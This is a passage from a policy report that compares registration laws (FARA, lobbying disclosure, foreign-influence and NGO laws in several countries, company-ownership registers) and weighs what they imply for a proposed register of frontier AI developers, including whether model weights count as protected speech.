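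The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York's *Memorandum of Law of the United States of America in Opposition* (2025) defends the broad reach of the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA). It argues that the Act covers agents of friendly countries as well as hostile ones, noting that Canada's national film board had been registered since 1947. It also argues that the Act bans no speech and only makes its source visible. Prosecutors cited *Meese v. Keene* to argue that the Act does not burden protected expression, although Keene had challenged a label rather than the duty to register. They added that courts had always upheld the Act. On their reading, a violation is wilful if the defendant knew that the conduct was unlawful, even without knowing about FARA itself.

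The Knight First Amendment Institute and ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025) conceded that making a covert lobbyist for a foreign state register probably raises no First Amendment problem, but it objected to the word "request". Read broadly, that word could turn a freelance journalist who accepts a commission from *The Economist*, or a priest who preaches on immigration after an address by the Pope, into a foreign agent. The priest is a weak example because a federal appeals court held in 1982, in a case about an Irish-American fundraising group, that a general appeal to the public is not enough to make someone a foreign agent, and that it matters whether the foreign principal asked particular people to do particular things. The journalist's commission would still meet that test.

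Broad laws also have a practical defence. Foreign governments can work through scholars, charities and journalists because people trust them, and exempting those groups would show governments whom to hire. *Harriss* illustrates the danger of drawing the line too narrowly. Robinson answers that a catch-all law lets officials choose whom to pursue, possibly for political reasons. In 1951 the Justice Department prosecuted W. E. B. Du Bois, the Black scholar and civil rights leader, over an anti-nuclear petition linked to a French group. The judge acquitted him, but Robinson says his reputation never recovered in his lifetime. Since 2018 members of Congress have used FARA to justify investigating environmental groups whose politics they dislike.

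Robinson would confine FARA to people who lobby policymakers under the real control of a foreign government or political party. That would exempt the church and the journalist. It might also exempt someone who passes notes of a private meeting to a foreign intelligence officer, since that is not lobbying. He points out, however, that a separate criminal law already covers undeclared agents of foreign governments.

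The Terry case will not settle the question. In February 2026 the judge refused to dismiss the indictment and, according to Setty's *NY Judge Rejects 1st Amendment Challenge In FARA Case* (2026), rejected the argument that criminal enforcement of FARA chills protected speech. On 13 October, weeks before the trial, prosecutors agreed to suspend the case for a year and drop it if Terry keeps to certain conditions, including limits on her contact with the South Korean government. The Korea Times' *US to drop S. Korea intelligence case against ex-CIA analyst* (2026) reports that she admitted no wrongdoing but acknowledged accepting handbags, meals and $37,000 for her programme from intelligence officers. According to ABC News' *US halts prosecution of former CIA analyst accused of aiding South Korean* (2026), she also acknowledged sharing notes from an off-the-record meeting with the Secretary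 of State. Prosecutors said only that the deal served both sides' interests. As a result, no jury will decide whether her conduct required registration, and no appeals court will review the judge's ruling.

### European courts on foreign-funding laws

European judges have been much more willing than American ones to treat the label that a registration law imposes as an injury in itself. Russia's 2012 law required nonprofits that took foreign money and engaged in "political activity" to register as foreign agents, mark their publications with that label and submit to extra audits. Ecodefence, an environmental group, and 72 other organisations complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in their favour in June 2022.

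The court accepted that a state may want transparency about who funds nonprofits. But Russian officials had interpreted "political activity" so loosely that groups could not predict what it covered, and any money from abroad counted, whatever the amount or purpose. The law also presumed that a foreign donor controlled the group and gave the group no way to prove otherwise. The judges found that Russians associated the label with spies and traitors, and that it was likely to deter and stigmatise. The US Supreme Court had relied on the statute's neutral definition, whereas the Strasbourg court considered how the public would understand the label. Russia had already left the Council of Europe, the body to which the court belongs, and did not comply with the ruling.

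Hungary's 2017 law was better drafted and set a clear threshold. An association had to register as an "organisation in receipt of support from abroad" once its foreign donations passed a fixed yearly sum, and had to report its larger donors. In *Commission v. Hungary* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice still found that the law broke EU rules on the free movement of capital and on privacy and association. The judges held that Hungary had treated all foreign money as suspect without showing a real and serious threat from the groups concerned. Hungary repealed the law the next year. A clear threshold therefore does not make a law proportionate, because the government must also explain why everyone above it deserves attention.

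Hungary had also argued that the Commission, which brought the case, should prove that donations had suffered. The court said it could judge the law's effects from its terms. The judges therefore did not need before-and-after studies, which are the way to measure how the two laws changed nonprofits' behaviour.

### How judges decide that a law chills people

Courts seem to have handled claims of chilled speech inconsistently, as Kendrick predicted. The NAACP produced witnesses to actual reprisals, but Texas lost *Thomas v. Collins* on Justice Rutledge's description of a nervous speaker. Keene offered a poll and lost. The California charities showed threats to their own supporters and won relief for tens of thousands of other charities that had shown nothing. These cases give little help in estimating how much speech a registration law suppresses.

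One reason is that courts hear only from people who go to court. A group that quietly drops a project has no penalty to appeal and no reason to pay a lawyer. ICNL reports that some nonprofits have stopped seeking foreign donors, and that one told the Justice Department that registering had made later grants harder to get. These accounts come from people in a position to know, but they are also opponents of the law. Court cases can also overstate the harm, since the groups that sue are likely to be those with the worst experiences.

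Judges also decide whether a law is valid, which is different from deciding whether it does more good than harm. Prosecutors' claim that no court has struck down FARA is evidence about constitutional doctrine, but not about whether the law has led charities to cancel conferences. Equally, a ruling against a law does not show that it silenced anyone, because in *Bonta* and *Commission v. Hungary* a risk of deterrence was enough.

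### Is building an AI model protected speech?

These tests apply to AI developers only if registration burdens speech or association, and courts have not settled whether a model is speech. The closest precedents concern computer code. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish encryption software, which American rules treated as a weapon that needed an export licence. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that source code was expression and that the licensing scheme was unconstitutional. The court withdrew the ruling so that more judges could hear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before they decided it. In 2001 another appeals court, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, agreed that code is speech but upheld an order that stopped a website from posting a program for unlocking DVDs, because the order was aimed at what the program did.

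Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, falls somewhere between the two. Researchers learn from published weights and build on them, which favours protection. But programmers write source code partly for other people to read, while nobody writes or reads weights that way, and most people want weights so they can run the model.

Training is further from speech, since it is months of computation with no audience. A developer could reply that the government may not single out the means of producing speech either. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on ink and paper that, because of a large exemption, fell on only a few big newspapers. New York's rule also applies to a few big companies. But the argument depends on treating a company that trains models as something like a newspaper, and a filing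 costs far less than a tax.

Judges have hesitated to treat even a model's output, its most speech-like part, as speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide proceed. The judge said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's words were speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case will not produce an appeals court ruling.

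### Names and contacts compared with opinions

Even if a court decided that training or publishing a model was speech, it would still have to consider what the state makes the developer disclose. Under *Zauderer* (1985), a Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisements, a rule that makes businesses give customers plain facts about their services usually survives if it is reasonably related to a legitimate purpose and not too burdensome. The Court limited this lenient test in 2018, when it ruled against a California law that made pregnancy centres opposed to abortion tell women about state-funded abortions.

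In recent cases about technology companies, judges have objected to laws that make companies give opinions. California required large social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism. X, Elon Musk's platform, sued, and in September 2024 a federal appeals court found that this part of the law was probably unconstitutional because it forced companies to take positions on contested subjects. In a February 2025 settlement, the state agreed not to enforce that part but kept the requirement to publish terms of service. In August 2024 the same court had blocked a California requirement that websites assess whether their content might harm children, because it made them give opinions on the subject.

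Musk's AI company, xAI, made a similar argument against a California law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. It sued in December 2025, and in March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. President Trump's December 2025 executive order on state AI laws raised the same issue, directing officials to look for laws whose disclosure requirements might violate the First Amendment.

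New York's disclosure statement contains no opinions and resembles the information about officers that the NAACP was willing to hand over. It differs greatly from California's donor forms, since it covers a handful of companies instead of 60,000 charities, and a new regulator has an obvious use for a telephone number. The requirement to list owners is closest to the disclosure at issue in *Bonta*, but investors in a company have a weaker claim to anonymity than supporters of a cause. In 2024, a judge in Alabama struck down the federal law that required most small companies to report their owners, ruling that it exceeded Congress's powers. An appeals court reversed that decision in December 2025, but by then the Treasury had already exempted American companies.

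New York's rule is weakest in requiring developers to file first, because a company that wanted to publish weights could compare itself to Thomas, who needed a card before he could speak. The comparison would probably fail, because Rutledge let states identify organisers who took money and New York's rule reaches only companies with very large revenues. A university laboratory or a volunteer project would have a much better argument if legislators lowered the thresholds to cover them. Giving developers some weeks to file after they crossed the threshold, as lobbyists have, would weaken the argument.

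Duties to assess and describe catastrophic risks are more open to legal challenge. A developer could argue that the probability of its model helping someone build a biological weapon is the kind of contested judgement that California could not demand from X. The state could answer that it is asking about the safety of a product, as it does with cars and drugs, and not about political speech. The state's argument seems stronger to me, but a court could go either way. A legislature that required names and risk assessments in the same filing would risk losing its list of names in a lawsuit over the assessments.

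## What audits and filing records show about compliance

Detailed audits of the American registers for foreign agents and lobbyists found that many foreign agents filed late and that most lobbyists could document what they had reported.

### The 2016 audit of FARA

The House Appropriations Committee asked the Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Inspector General, to review how the department enforced FARA. The Inspector General's *Audit of the National Security Division's Enforcement and Administration* (2016) examined the filings of 78 registrants, about 22% of the total. The auditors picked agents because they had received large payments or had oddities in their files, such as duplicate registrations, so they warned against applying the results to all registrants.

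| Filing | Deadline | Number checked | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| First registration | 10 days after the agreement | 13 | 8 (2 had no date) |
| New contract of an existing registrant | 10 days after the agreement | 86 | 49 (3 had no date) |
| Six-monthly supplement | 30 days after the period ends | 78 registrants | 39 registrants, at least once (5 owed none) |
| Material sent out for the client | 48 hours after sending | 498 items | 278 (41 had no date) |

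The late first registrations arrived between 7 and 343 days after the deadline. Some of those agents may not have known about the Act, but that cannot explain the late contracts, because agents who had already registered missed the same deadline by an average of 57 days. They had little reason to hurry, since the FARA Unit could not fine anyone for lateness. The department had asked Congress for that power twice in the 1990s, but by 2016 the staff no longer wanted it because they thought fines might discourage people from coming forward.

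Eight of the 78 registrants had filed no supplement since the start of 2013. The Unit's staff believed these agents had probably finished their work and neglected to say so, but the auditors said some might still be active.

The Unit considered the 48-hour deadline outdated, since registrants now post on social media all day, and said that policing it would take staff away from more important work. Low compliance with the rule probably shows that it was a bad rule. Almost half of the items also lacked the label that identifies the sender as a foreign agent. But the auditors found that the required documents were generally complete, so their findings concern lateness much more than concealment.

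The Unit had eight employees and looked for unregistered agents by reading news, websites and lobbying filings. In ten years it sent about 130 letters asking people to explain why they had not registered, and 38 of the recipients then registered. The others had no duty to register, or the Unit was still making enquiries about them. The Unit could not force anyone to hand over documents. The department had asked for that power in 1991 and 1999, and the auditors thought it would be useful but open to abuse without strict controls.

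Prosecutors brought seven criminal cases under FARA between 1966 and 2015. One ended in a conviction at trial, two in guilty pleas under FARA and two in guilty pleas to other charges. The other two failed, one because of a time limit and one after the main prosecutor resigned. Many FBI agents told the auditors that the National Security Division was reluctant to approve charges. The division replied that wilful violations are hard to prove, and that the number of prosecutions is a poor measure of success because FARA is mainly meant to get people to disclose their work.

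A letter is enough for someone who didn't know about the law, but it will not persuade someone who is deliberately hiding. The division kept no record of the cases it turned down, so the auditors could not check whether it had been too cautious.

FBI agents and prosecutors said that the wish to avoid registering often came from the American agent, who wanted to look independent, and that foreign clients tended not to care. The FARA Unit disagreed about the clients. If the FBI was right, people stay off this register more because of stigma than because of paperwork.

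### Why FARA registrations fell in the 1990s

The number of active FARA registrants peaked at 916 in 1987 and fell to 360 by the end of 2014. The number of foreign clients fell from 2,079 in 1991 to 561 by the same date. Most of the decline came in the mid-1990s, after the government began charging registrants a fee in 1993 and Congress, in 1995, let people who lobbied for foreign companies register under the Lobbying Disclosure Act instead.

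The Unit's staff blamed both changes. The Inspector General agreed that both had probably contributed but could not determine how much. The 1995 exemption seems more important, because it released a whole class of lobbyists from FARA, while a fee of $305 per client is small compared with most lobbying contracts. But in 2010 the division rejected a proposal to raise the fee because it worried that an increase might discourage registration.

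Lobbyists who used the exemption were avoiding FARA lawfully, as Congress intended. But the Unit feared that foreign governments would use it too, by hiring lobbyists through companies they controlled. The exemption also means that someone who does a little lobbying for a foreign company may not have to register under either law, because the lobbying law exempts small contracts. The division wanted Congress to end the exemption, but the auditors recommended that the division study its effects first.

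### What changed after 2017

Special Counsel Robert Mueller's investigation of Russian interference in the 2016 election made the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) much better known. *The Foreign Agents Registration Act* (Barry 2026) reports that the Justice Department charged seven people under FARA in the wake of the investigation. In 2019 the head of the department's National Security Division said that enforcing FARA had become a priority. The number of registrants active at some point in the year rose 72%, from 346 in 2015 to 595 in 2025, and the number of foreign clients rose 78%.

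Congress did not change the duty to register in those years, so this is the best evidence from FARA that people respond to the risk of punishment. But it only compares one register at two dates. Foreign governments may also have hired more lobbyists, and some people may have registered only to be safe, as the National Wildlife Federation apparently did.

Requests for the department's advice also rose. Keating (2022), in *Comments to the Department of Justice on Clarification and Modernization*, reports 14 requests for advisory opinions between 2013 and 2016, roughly four a year, and more than ninety between 2017 and 2021, roughly eighteen a year. Keating wrote for the Institute for Free Speech, which wants a narrower FARA. He sees the increase as a sign that the law is unclear, but it could equally mean that people had begun to take an old duty seriously.

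The audit does not support Keating's further claim that FBI agents admitted to the auditors that they welcomed FARA's power to deter lawful speech. The agents spoke of deterring undisclosed influence and misconduct. However, they also valued the threat of charges for turning suspects into informants, which gives some support to his worry about how officials might use a broad law.

In 2022 the Justice Department brought its first civil lawsuit under the Foreign Agents Registration Act in more than thirty years, seeking to make the casino developer Steve Wynn register for work he had allegedly done for China in 2017. Wynn denied being an agent. A federal court dismissed the case, and in 2024 an appeals court upheld the dismissal, ruling that the department could not use a civil suit to make someone register after the relationship with the foreign client had ended. The department therefore can't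 use such a suit against an agent who avoids detection until the work is over.

The ruling became more important after Bondi's memorandum of February 2025 restricted criminal charges. According to Covington's *Attorney General Issues Memorandum Regarding FARA Criminal Enforcement* (2025), Bondi told the FARA Unit to focus on civil enforcement, new regulations and public guidance. The memorandum also closed the Foreign Influence Task Force, according to FARA.us, a law firm's site about the Act. The site argues that a presidential memorandum in September 2025 revived enforcement, and Barry says the administration now plans to use FARA against domestic terrorism and political violence.

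On 16 September 2026 the Justice Department publicly reminded foreign agents of the penalties for failing to register. The law firm Wiley, in *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents*, described the previous year's enforcement as relatively limited. Barry's figure of 595 includes anyone active at any time in 2025, so it cannot show whether people left the register after Bondi's memorandum.

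### How accurate registered lobbyists are

The Lobbying Disclosure Act requires the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, to check lobbyists' filings every year. GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026) used random samples, so its results, unlike the FARA audit's, apply to the whole register. GAO drew 101 quarterly reports from a population of about 71,500, leaving out reports with no activity or less than $5,000 of income or spending. It interviewed the lobbyists and asked for documents supporting their filings. It also compared 160 reports of political donations with Federal Election Commission records.

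Lobbyists could document their income or expenses for an estimated 94% of the quarterly reports, and the work of every named lobbyist for an estimated 80%. Most of these estimates have margins of error of up to ten percentage points. Missing records are weak evidence of a false report, because the law does not require lobbyists to keep them.

An estimated 22% of the lobbying reports may have left out a lobbyist's earlier government job. GAO looked for those jobs on firms' websites and in a commercial database rather than relying on the lobbyists' own papers. An estimated 7% of donation reports omitted at least one donation.

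Being checked seems to make people correct their filings. Lobbyists amended nine of the 101 quarterly reports after GAO contacted them, including three before the interview. They also amended all 14 donation reports where GAO found something missing.

GAO also found that for nine years it had understated lobbyists' compliance on some items, by up to 11 percentage points, because it counted entries that the lobbyists said did not apply to that quarter. GAO's *2024 Lobbying Disclosure* (2025) estimated that 97% of newly registered lobbyists filed the quarterly report they owed.

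By December 2025 the US Attorney's office in Washington had received 12,391 referrals over missing reports for 2016 to 2025, and lobbyists had since filed the reports in about 46% of these cases. Many of the unresolved cases concern people who no longer work for the firm. In 2025 the office began sending automatic emails, and officials said lobbyists answered these faster than letters or calls, though nobody had measured the difference. The office took no civil or criminal action against any lobbyist that year.

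Filing is fairly accurate even though the office hardly ever punishes anyone. One reason may be that filing is easy, as 85 of the 95 lobbyists who answered GAO's question said. Officials also know who owes the next report, and journalists and rival firms can read the reports.

### Counting people who never filed

If 200 people are required to register, 100 do, and 95 of those file accurately, auditors of the register will find 95% compliance. Only 47.5% of the people covered by the law have obeyed it. Checking every filing would not change the auditors' result, because the other 100 people are not in the register.

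Roll Call's *GAO Report on Lobbying* (2014) criticized an earlier GAO audit for not covering unregistered lobbyists. GAO acknowledges this limit, saying that the law does not require it to look for them and that doing so was outside its scope. Referrals to prosecutors also miss unregistered lobbyists, because they begin when someone who has already registered fails to file a report.

To find lobbyists who have not registered, researchers need a second list that does not depend on the register. In 2013 the political scientist Tim LaPira took a sample of people from a commercial directory of Washington lobbyists and looked for them in the official filings. About half were missing. He concluded that there was roughly one unregistered lobbyist for every registered one, and that total spending was about double the reported figure. Another political scientist, James Thurber, estimated that around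 100,000 people worked in the influence business when about 12,000 were registered. His figure is an expert's guess and covers a much wider group, including people who run advertising and grassroots campaigns.

Neither estimate measures lawbreaking. Many of the government relations workers listed in a commercial directory do too little lobbying to meet the legal definition. LaPira's figure is good evidence that the register omits much of the industry, but it cannot show how many of the missing people are evading the law.

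The equivalent figure for FARA is even less well supported. Barry says GAO found in 1990 that only about half of the foreign lobbyists who should have registered had done so, but his source is a 2007 magazine article. The Inspector General's summary of the same GAO report mentions late and inadequate filings but not this figure.

### The 20% test and the fall in registered lobbyists

The 20% test in the lobbying law is easy to avoid because it measures lobbying, including preparation and research as well as meetings, as a share of all the time spent on a client. A former senator's aide who works 60 hours for a drug company in a quarter and spends 15 of them lobbying meets the time test, at 25%. If the company also buys 20 hours of general business advice from the aide, the share falls to 15 hours out of 80, or just under 19%, and the aide no longer counts as a lobbyist despite doing the same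 amount of lobbying.

Avoiding lobbyist registration is easier than staying under the size thresholds described earlier, since a firm that stays at 49 employees has to limit its hiring. Critics named the gap in the lobbying rules the "Daschle loophole" after Tom Daschle, a former Senate majority leader who advised clients for years as a policy expert and registered as a lobbyist only in 2016. A threshold based on an absolute amount, such as hours of lobbying, would close the gap.

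In 2007, after a series of lobbying scandals, Congress tightened the lobbying disclosure law. It doubled the number of required activity reports to four a year, added reports on donations, raised the maximum civil fine from $50,000 to $200,000 and introduced prison terms. The Center for Responsive Politics, which compiles the filings, counted about 14,800 registered lobbyists in 2007 and about 12,300 in 2013. Reported spending was higher in 2013 than in 2007, so the lobbying business had not shrunk even though the number of registered lobbyists had fallen.

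The 2007 law was probably only part of the reason people left the register. In January 2009 President Obama restricted agencies from hiring people who had recently been registered to lobby them, which gave lobbyists who wanted those jobs a strong reason to leave the register. Some lobbyists may also have lost their jobs in the recession. The Center found that almost half of the people who dropped off the register between 2011 and 2012 still worked for the same employer.

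Some of the lobbyists who stopped filing had probably cut their lobbying to below 20% of their time, which is avoidance. Others may have kept lobbying as much as before, which is evasion. A third group may never have needed to register, and left once the penalties for mistakes increased. Telling these groups apart would require their timesheets, which no official or researcher has.

### Registers in Australia, Britain and the European Union

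Australia began its Foreign Influence Transparency Scheme in December 2018, amid concern about covert Chinese influence. Unlike FARA, it applies only when the foreign client is a government, a political organisation, or a company or person closely tied to one, so an ordinary foreign charity doesn't count. Breaking the law can lead to prison.

Despite the narrower wording, the scheme caught the wrong people. In 2019 officials suggested that Tony Abbott, a former prime minister, might have to register because he was speaking at a conservative conference with an American co-host, but he refused. Kevin Rudd, another former prime minister, listed interviews with foreign public broadcasters such as the BBC. Malcolm Turnbull, whose government had introduced the scheme, told a parliamentary committee in 2023 that nobody reading the register would think the Chinese Communist Party's influence organisations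 were active in Australia.

The committee, which oversees intelligence and security laws, reported in March 2024 that the scheme had serious flaws and needed substantial reform. No one had been prosecuted under it by then. The committee did not know how many agents had failed to register, but the activity that had prompted the law was almost absent from the register, which is quite strong evidence that agents were evading the law or that officials were not looking for them.

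Britain's Foreign Influence Registration Scheme, which started on 1 July 2025, has two levels. Anyone whom a foreign state directs to influence British politics must register within 28 days. For countries that ministers name, initially Russia and Iran, the duty covers almost any activity the state directs, and the person must register before starting it. The scheme requires direction by a foreign power, so a request from a foreign company would not be enough.

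Someone helping a Russian intelligence officer is very unlikely to register. The second level will probably be most useful to prosecutors, who can charge someone for failing to register without proving that the secret work did any harm. FBI agents in the 2016 audit wanted to use FARA in a similar way. The law requires ministers to report yearly on registrations and prosecutions, but it is too early to judge compliance.

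The European Union encourages lobbyists to register by restricting access instead of imposing penalties. Its Transparency Register, which the Parliament and the Commission set up in 2011, has no criminal sanctions, and organisations may lawfully stay off it. But since late 2014 commissioners have agreed to meet only registered lobbyists, and the Parliament gives long-term entry badges only to people from registered organisations. By 2023 the register listed more than 12,000 organisations.

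Organisations that want to meet a commissioner therefore have a good reason to register, but others do not. In 2024 the European Court of Auditors, which audits EU spending, found that the rules left out unplanned meetings, phone calls and emails, and mostly did not apply to contact with junior officials. A lobbyist can lawfully avoid the register by speaking to the junior official who drafts a rule instead of the commissioner who signs it. The auditors also found weak checks on the information registrants gave about themselves.

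### The American register of company owners

The largest registration scheme in this group collapsed before most of the companies it covered had filed. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021 to stop criminals from hiding money in anonymous companies. It required most small companies to tell the Treasury's financial crime office, FinCEN, who owned or controlled them. Companies with more than 20 full-time employees in the US and over $5 million in sales were exempt, because the government already knew more about them.

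FinCEN expected reports from about 32.6 million companies in the first year. Filing online was free, and FinCEN estimated that a company with a simple structure would spend about $85 preparing and submitting its report, but the total cost to the economy came to more than $20 billion in the first year. Anyone who wilfully failed to file could be fined $591 a day and imprisoned for up to two years.

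Existing companies had until 1 January 2025 to file. In December 2024, press reports put the number of filings at roughly ten million, less than a third of the expected total. Many small business owners had probably never heard of the requirement, and others were waiting for the courts because a judge in Alabama had ruled against the law.

On 3 December 2024, a judge in Texas suspended the law across the country. Twenty days later an appeals panel reinstated it, and three days after that another panel of the same court suspended it again. The Supreme Court lifted the Texas order in January 2025, but a second Texas judge's order kept the rule on hold until February. FinCEN then set a new deadline of 21 March, but on that day it exempted all companies formed in the United States. Only foreign companies registered to do business there still had to report, and FinCEN expected about 12,000 of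 them to do so each year.

Owners who had filed on time had spent money they could have saved, without consequence, by ignoring the requirement. The law left little doubt about who had to file, but each ruling against it made it less likely that anyone would have to comply. Companies may remember this when the next register is challenged in court.

Britain has had much less trouble getting companies to file. Since 2016, British companies have had to name the people who control them in their regular filings with Companies House, the national company registry. Companies House can dissolve a company that stops filing, and nearly all companies comply. For years, however, it had little power to question the information it received, and campaigners found many implausible entries. Adding a new requirement to an existing filing is a good way to get companies to submit information, but it doesn't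 ensure that the information is accurate.

### What went with high compliance

Compliance seems to have been best where registration gave people something they needed, such as a meeting with a commissioner or the right to keep a company in existence. It was also good where officials already had people's names and addresses and could ask for the next report, as with registered lobbyists. The growth in FARA registrations after 2017 suggests that visible prosecutions also help.

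The evidence for each of these is weak. The schemes differ in whom they cover, what they require and how much the people covered want to hide, so another difference could explain the results. Lobbyists, for example, have ordinary clients and little to hide, while someone working secretly for a foreign government has a lot to lose by filing. Nobody introduced any of these features for some people and not others, and only the FARA figures cover a change over time.

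Severe penalties are not enough to produce high compliance if officials hardly ever use them. FARA before 2017, the Australian scheme and the Corporate Transparency Act all threatened people with prison, and none of them achieved it. Clear wording is not enough either. Most American companies could easily tell that the Corporate Transparency Act covered them, yet most had still not filed a month before the deadline.

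A register of frontier AI developers would be easier to audit in one respect, because officials could probably use published models, chip purchases and revenue to list the companies likely to be covered, then compare that list with the filings. Nobody could compile such a list of Washington's lobbyists or of 32 million small companies.

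## Before-and-after studies and experiments on people who must register

Auditors can find people who should have registered by checking the register against another list, but no list records the work that people gave up because of the requirement. Researchers have looked for this effect in before-and-after studies, mostly of harsh laws against foreign-funded activists, and in experiments that test mild duties on ordinary citizens. An AI register would fall somewhere between those laws and those duties.

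### Ethiopia's 2009 law and its repeal

Ethiopia's government blamed foreign-funded groups for the unrest after the 2005 election. In February 2009 it passed a law that made charities and associations register again under new rules. Only groups that raised at least 90% of their money in Ethiopia could work on human rights, conflict resolution, or equality between the sexes and between ethnic groups. There were few domestic donors, so most rights groups had relied on foreign grants.

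*Who Survived?* (Dupuy, Ron and Prakash, 2015) found that most of the country's local human rights groups disappeared, as did most "briefcase" non-governmental organisations (NGOs), which are sham groups living off foreign money. The survivors either rebranded or switched from forbidden to permitted work. *Restrictions and Reforms* (Shanahan, 2023), a student thesis, reproduces the 2015 paper's counts. The number of registered local NGOs fell by a quarter, from 2,275 in 2009 to 1,701 in 2011, while the number of international NGOs fell only from 266 to 262.

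The drop among rights groups was much steeper. *Civil Society Under Assault* (Brechenmacher 2017) reports that only about 10% of 125 local rights groups registered again. Even if all the others had closed, they would explain only about a fifth of the fall in local NGOs. Much of the rest probably came from groups that did little disappearing, which is what a government would want from an honest re-registration. The fall of a quarter therefore exaggerates the damage to Ethiopian charities in general and hides the near-collapse of rights groups.

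The few groups that kept working on human rights shrank. Brechenmacher reports that the budget of the Human Rights Council, which documented abuses through branch offices across the country, fell from $351,000 in 2008 to $26,300 in 2011. The Ethiopian Women Lawyers Association cut 70% of its staff and closed a hotline that had taken 7,332 calls in its first eight months. The new law was only one of the pressures on them. The regulator also froze both groups' bank accounts, and a broad anti-terrorism law passed in the same year frightened half of the Human Rights Council's staff into leaving the country.

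Gebre (2017) argues in *Reality Checks* that researchers have dwelt too much on these cases. Gebre interviewed 137 people and held 20 focus groups between 2011 and 2014. Rights groups, Gebre notes, made up only 120 of Ethiopia's 3,128 organisations in 2008. Some health and education charities deleted the word "rights" from their mission statements but delivered the same services in much the same way. This is a fair correction to the closure figures, but the regulator later closed some groups for straying outside their permitted work, and a count of organisations gives a small rights monitor the same weight as a small clinic.

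Ethiopia replaced the law in 2019, which also allows a test of what happens when restrictions are lifted. ICNL's *From Legal Reform to Institutional Practice* (2026) describes 11 organisations, of which ten named the return of foreign funding as the most important change and seven reported less self-censorship. This recovery would be hard to explain if the old law had only removed sham groups. However, the study could not include groups that had closed for good, and the repeal came during a wider political opening in which the government released prisoners and invited exiles home. That opening did not last, and Human Rights Watch's *Ethiopia* (2025) condemned draft amendments that would again bar foreign-funded groups from political advocacy.

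### Russia's foreign-agent law

Russia's 2012 law, unlike Ethiopia's, still allowed nonprofits to take foreign money, and almost none of the nonprofits it covered registered as foreign agents. In June 2014 parliament let the Justice Ministry add groups without their consent, and after that the register mainly showed which groups officials had decided to add.

Amnesty International UK's *Four years of Putin's foreign agents law has 'shackled and silenced' NGOs* (2016) counted 148 groups that the ministry had listed by November 2016, of which 27, or 18%, had closed altogether. Human Rights Watch (2017) found a much higher rate among environmental groups. Of the 18 whose current or former directors it interviewed, 14 had closed or suspended all work, three carried on with the label, and one gave up foreign funding and eventually got off the list. Another 11 groups declined to talk or could not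 be found, so the share of all 29 that had stopped work was between 48% and 86%, depending on how many of those 11 were still working.

The two figures differ partly because Amnesty left out groups that had only suspended work. Some closures were also not final, since several environmental groups reopened in another form. Russian activists avoided the law by moving their work into companies, informal groups or branches abroad. Tysiachniouk, Tulaeva and Henry (2018), in *Civil Society under the Law 'On Foreign Agents'*, classified the survival strategies of environmental NGOs and found that the law had disrupted how they raised money and worked with partners abroad. *Stigmatization by an Authoritarian Government* sorts the responses of Russian NGOs into persisting, adjusting, disputing and evading. These qualitative studies are good evidence of how groups reacted, but not of how common each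 reaction was.

None of this research has a proper comparison group. Foreign donors were leaving Russia in the same years, especially after a 2015 law let prosecutors ban "undesirable" foreign organisations, so some listed groups would have lost their grants anyway. But counts of closures among listed groups leave out those that avoided the register by no longer seeking foreign money before the ministry noticed them.

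Russia's parliament also extended the foreign agent law to media outlets in 2017 and later to individuals. Since 2022, officials have been able to list people for being under "foreign influence", even if they receive no foreign money. The Wilson Center's *Russian “Foreign Agents” Scenario* counts 16 new designations in 2020, 113 in 2021, 188 in 2022 and 227 in 2023.

### India and Georgia

India's Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act is a licensing law, although Indian officials call it registration. A nonprofit needs a certificate from the home ministry to receive foreign money, and the ministry can refuse, cancel or decline to renew it. Amendments in 2020 stopped nonprofits from passing foreign money to each other, cut the share of it they could spend on administration from 50% to 20%, and required them all to receive it through one bank branch in New Delhi.

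India's home ministry has cancelled more than 20,000 licences to receive foreign money since 2011. In 2015 it cancelled almost 9,000 because the holders had not filed annual returns. It had sent warnings to more than 10,000 groups and received 229 replies, which suggests that many had closed or no longer cared about foreign money. Almost 6,000 more licences lapsed at the start of 2022, and most of the holders had not applied to renew them. These figures don't distinguish charities that had closed from those that gave up because the rules were too burdensome. Rigorous before-and-after studies of Indian nonprofits' work are scarce, even though India has far more licence holders than Ethiopia ever had NGOs.

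Georgia's parliament passed a law in 2024 that required nonprofits and media outlets with more than 20% of their income from abroad to register as "pursuing the interests of a foreign power". Fewer than 500 organisations had registered by the September deadline, although Georgia has thousands of active nonprofits, and many of the best-known groups publicly refused. This is the clearest recent case of an open boycott. The groups that refused already made their funders public, so secrecy was not their motive.

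Parliament responded with heavier measures. The Social Justice Center, a Georgian human rights group, says the country's nonprofits have been hurt by the 2024 law, a 2025 law on foreign agents, a change to the law on grants and the seizure of bank accounts. Under the grants rule, a foreign donor needs government approval before paying a Georgian group. In August 2025 a court froze the Social Justice Center's own accounts, among others.

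Most groups were still there to resist the later measures, so the 2024 register alone had not closed them. But nobody can tell from closures since then how much each law contributed, because the United States froze most of its foreign aid in January 2025. That freeze would have emptied many Georgian offices even without the laws.

### Separating the label, the money and the paperwork

These laws combine several burdens that an AI register could include or leave out.

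| Law | Label | Limits on foreign money | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia, 2009 | None | At most 10% for rights work | Annual reports, power to close groups |
| Russia, 2012 | "Foreign agent" | None in the original law | Extra audits and reports |
| India, since 2020 | None | Licence needed, no passing money on | Annual returns, power to cancel |
| Georgia, 2024 | "Pursuing the interests of a foreign power" | None until 2025 | Yearly declaration, official monitoring |

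The funding limit did the most visible damage. Ethiopian rights groups faced no insulting label, yet most stopped doing rights work, and the ten organisations in ICNL's study that praised the repeal did so because it restored funding. Similarly, *Are Donors Really Responding?*, a 2023 paper covering every country that received aid between 1981 and 2012, found that donors scale back their operations where governments pass laws against NGOs. A registration requirement alone would not stop anyone from raising money, so these results provide little evidence about its effects.

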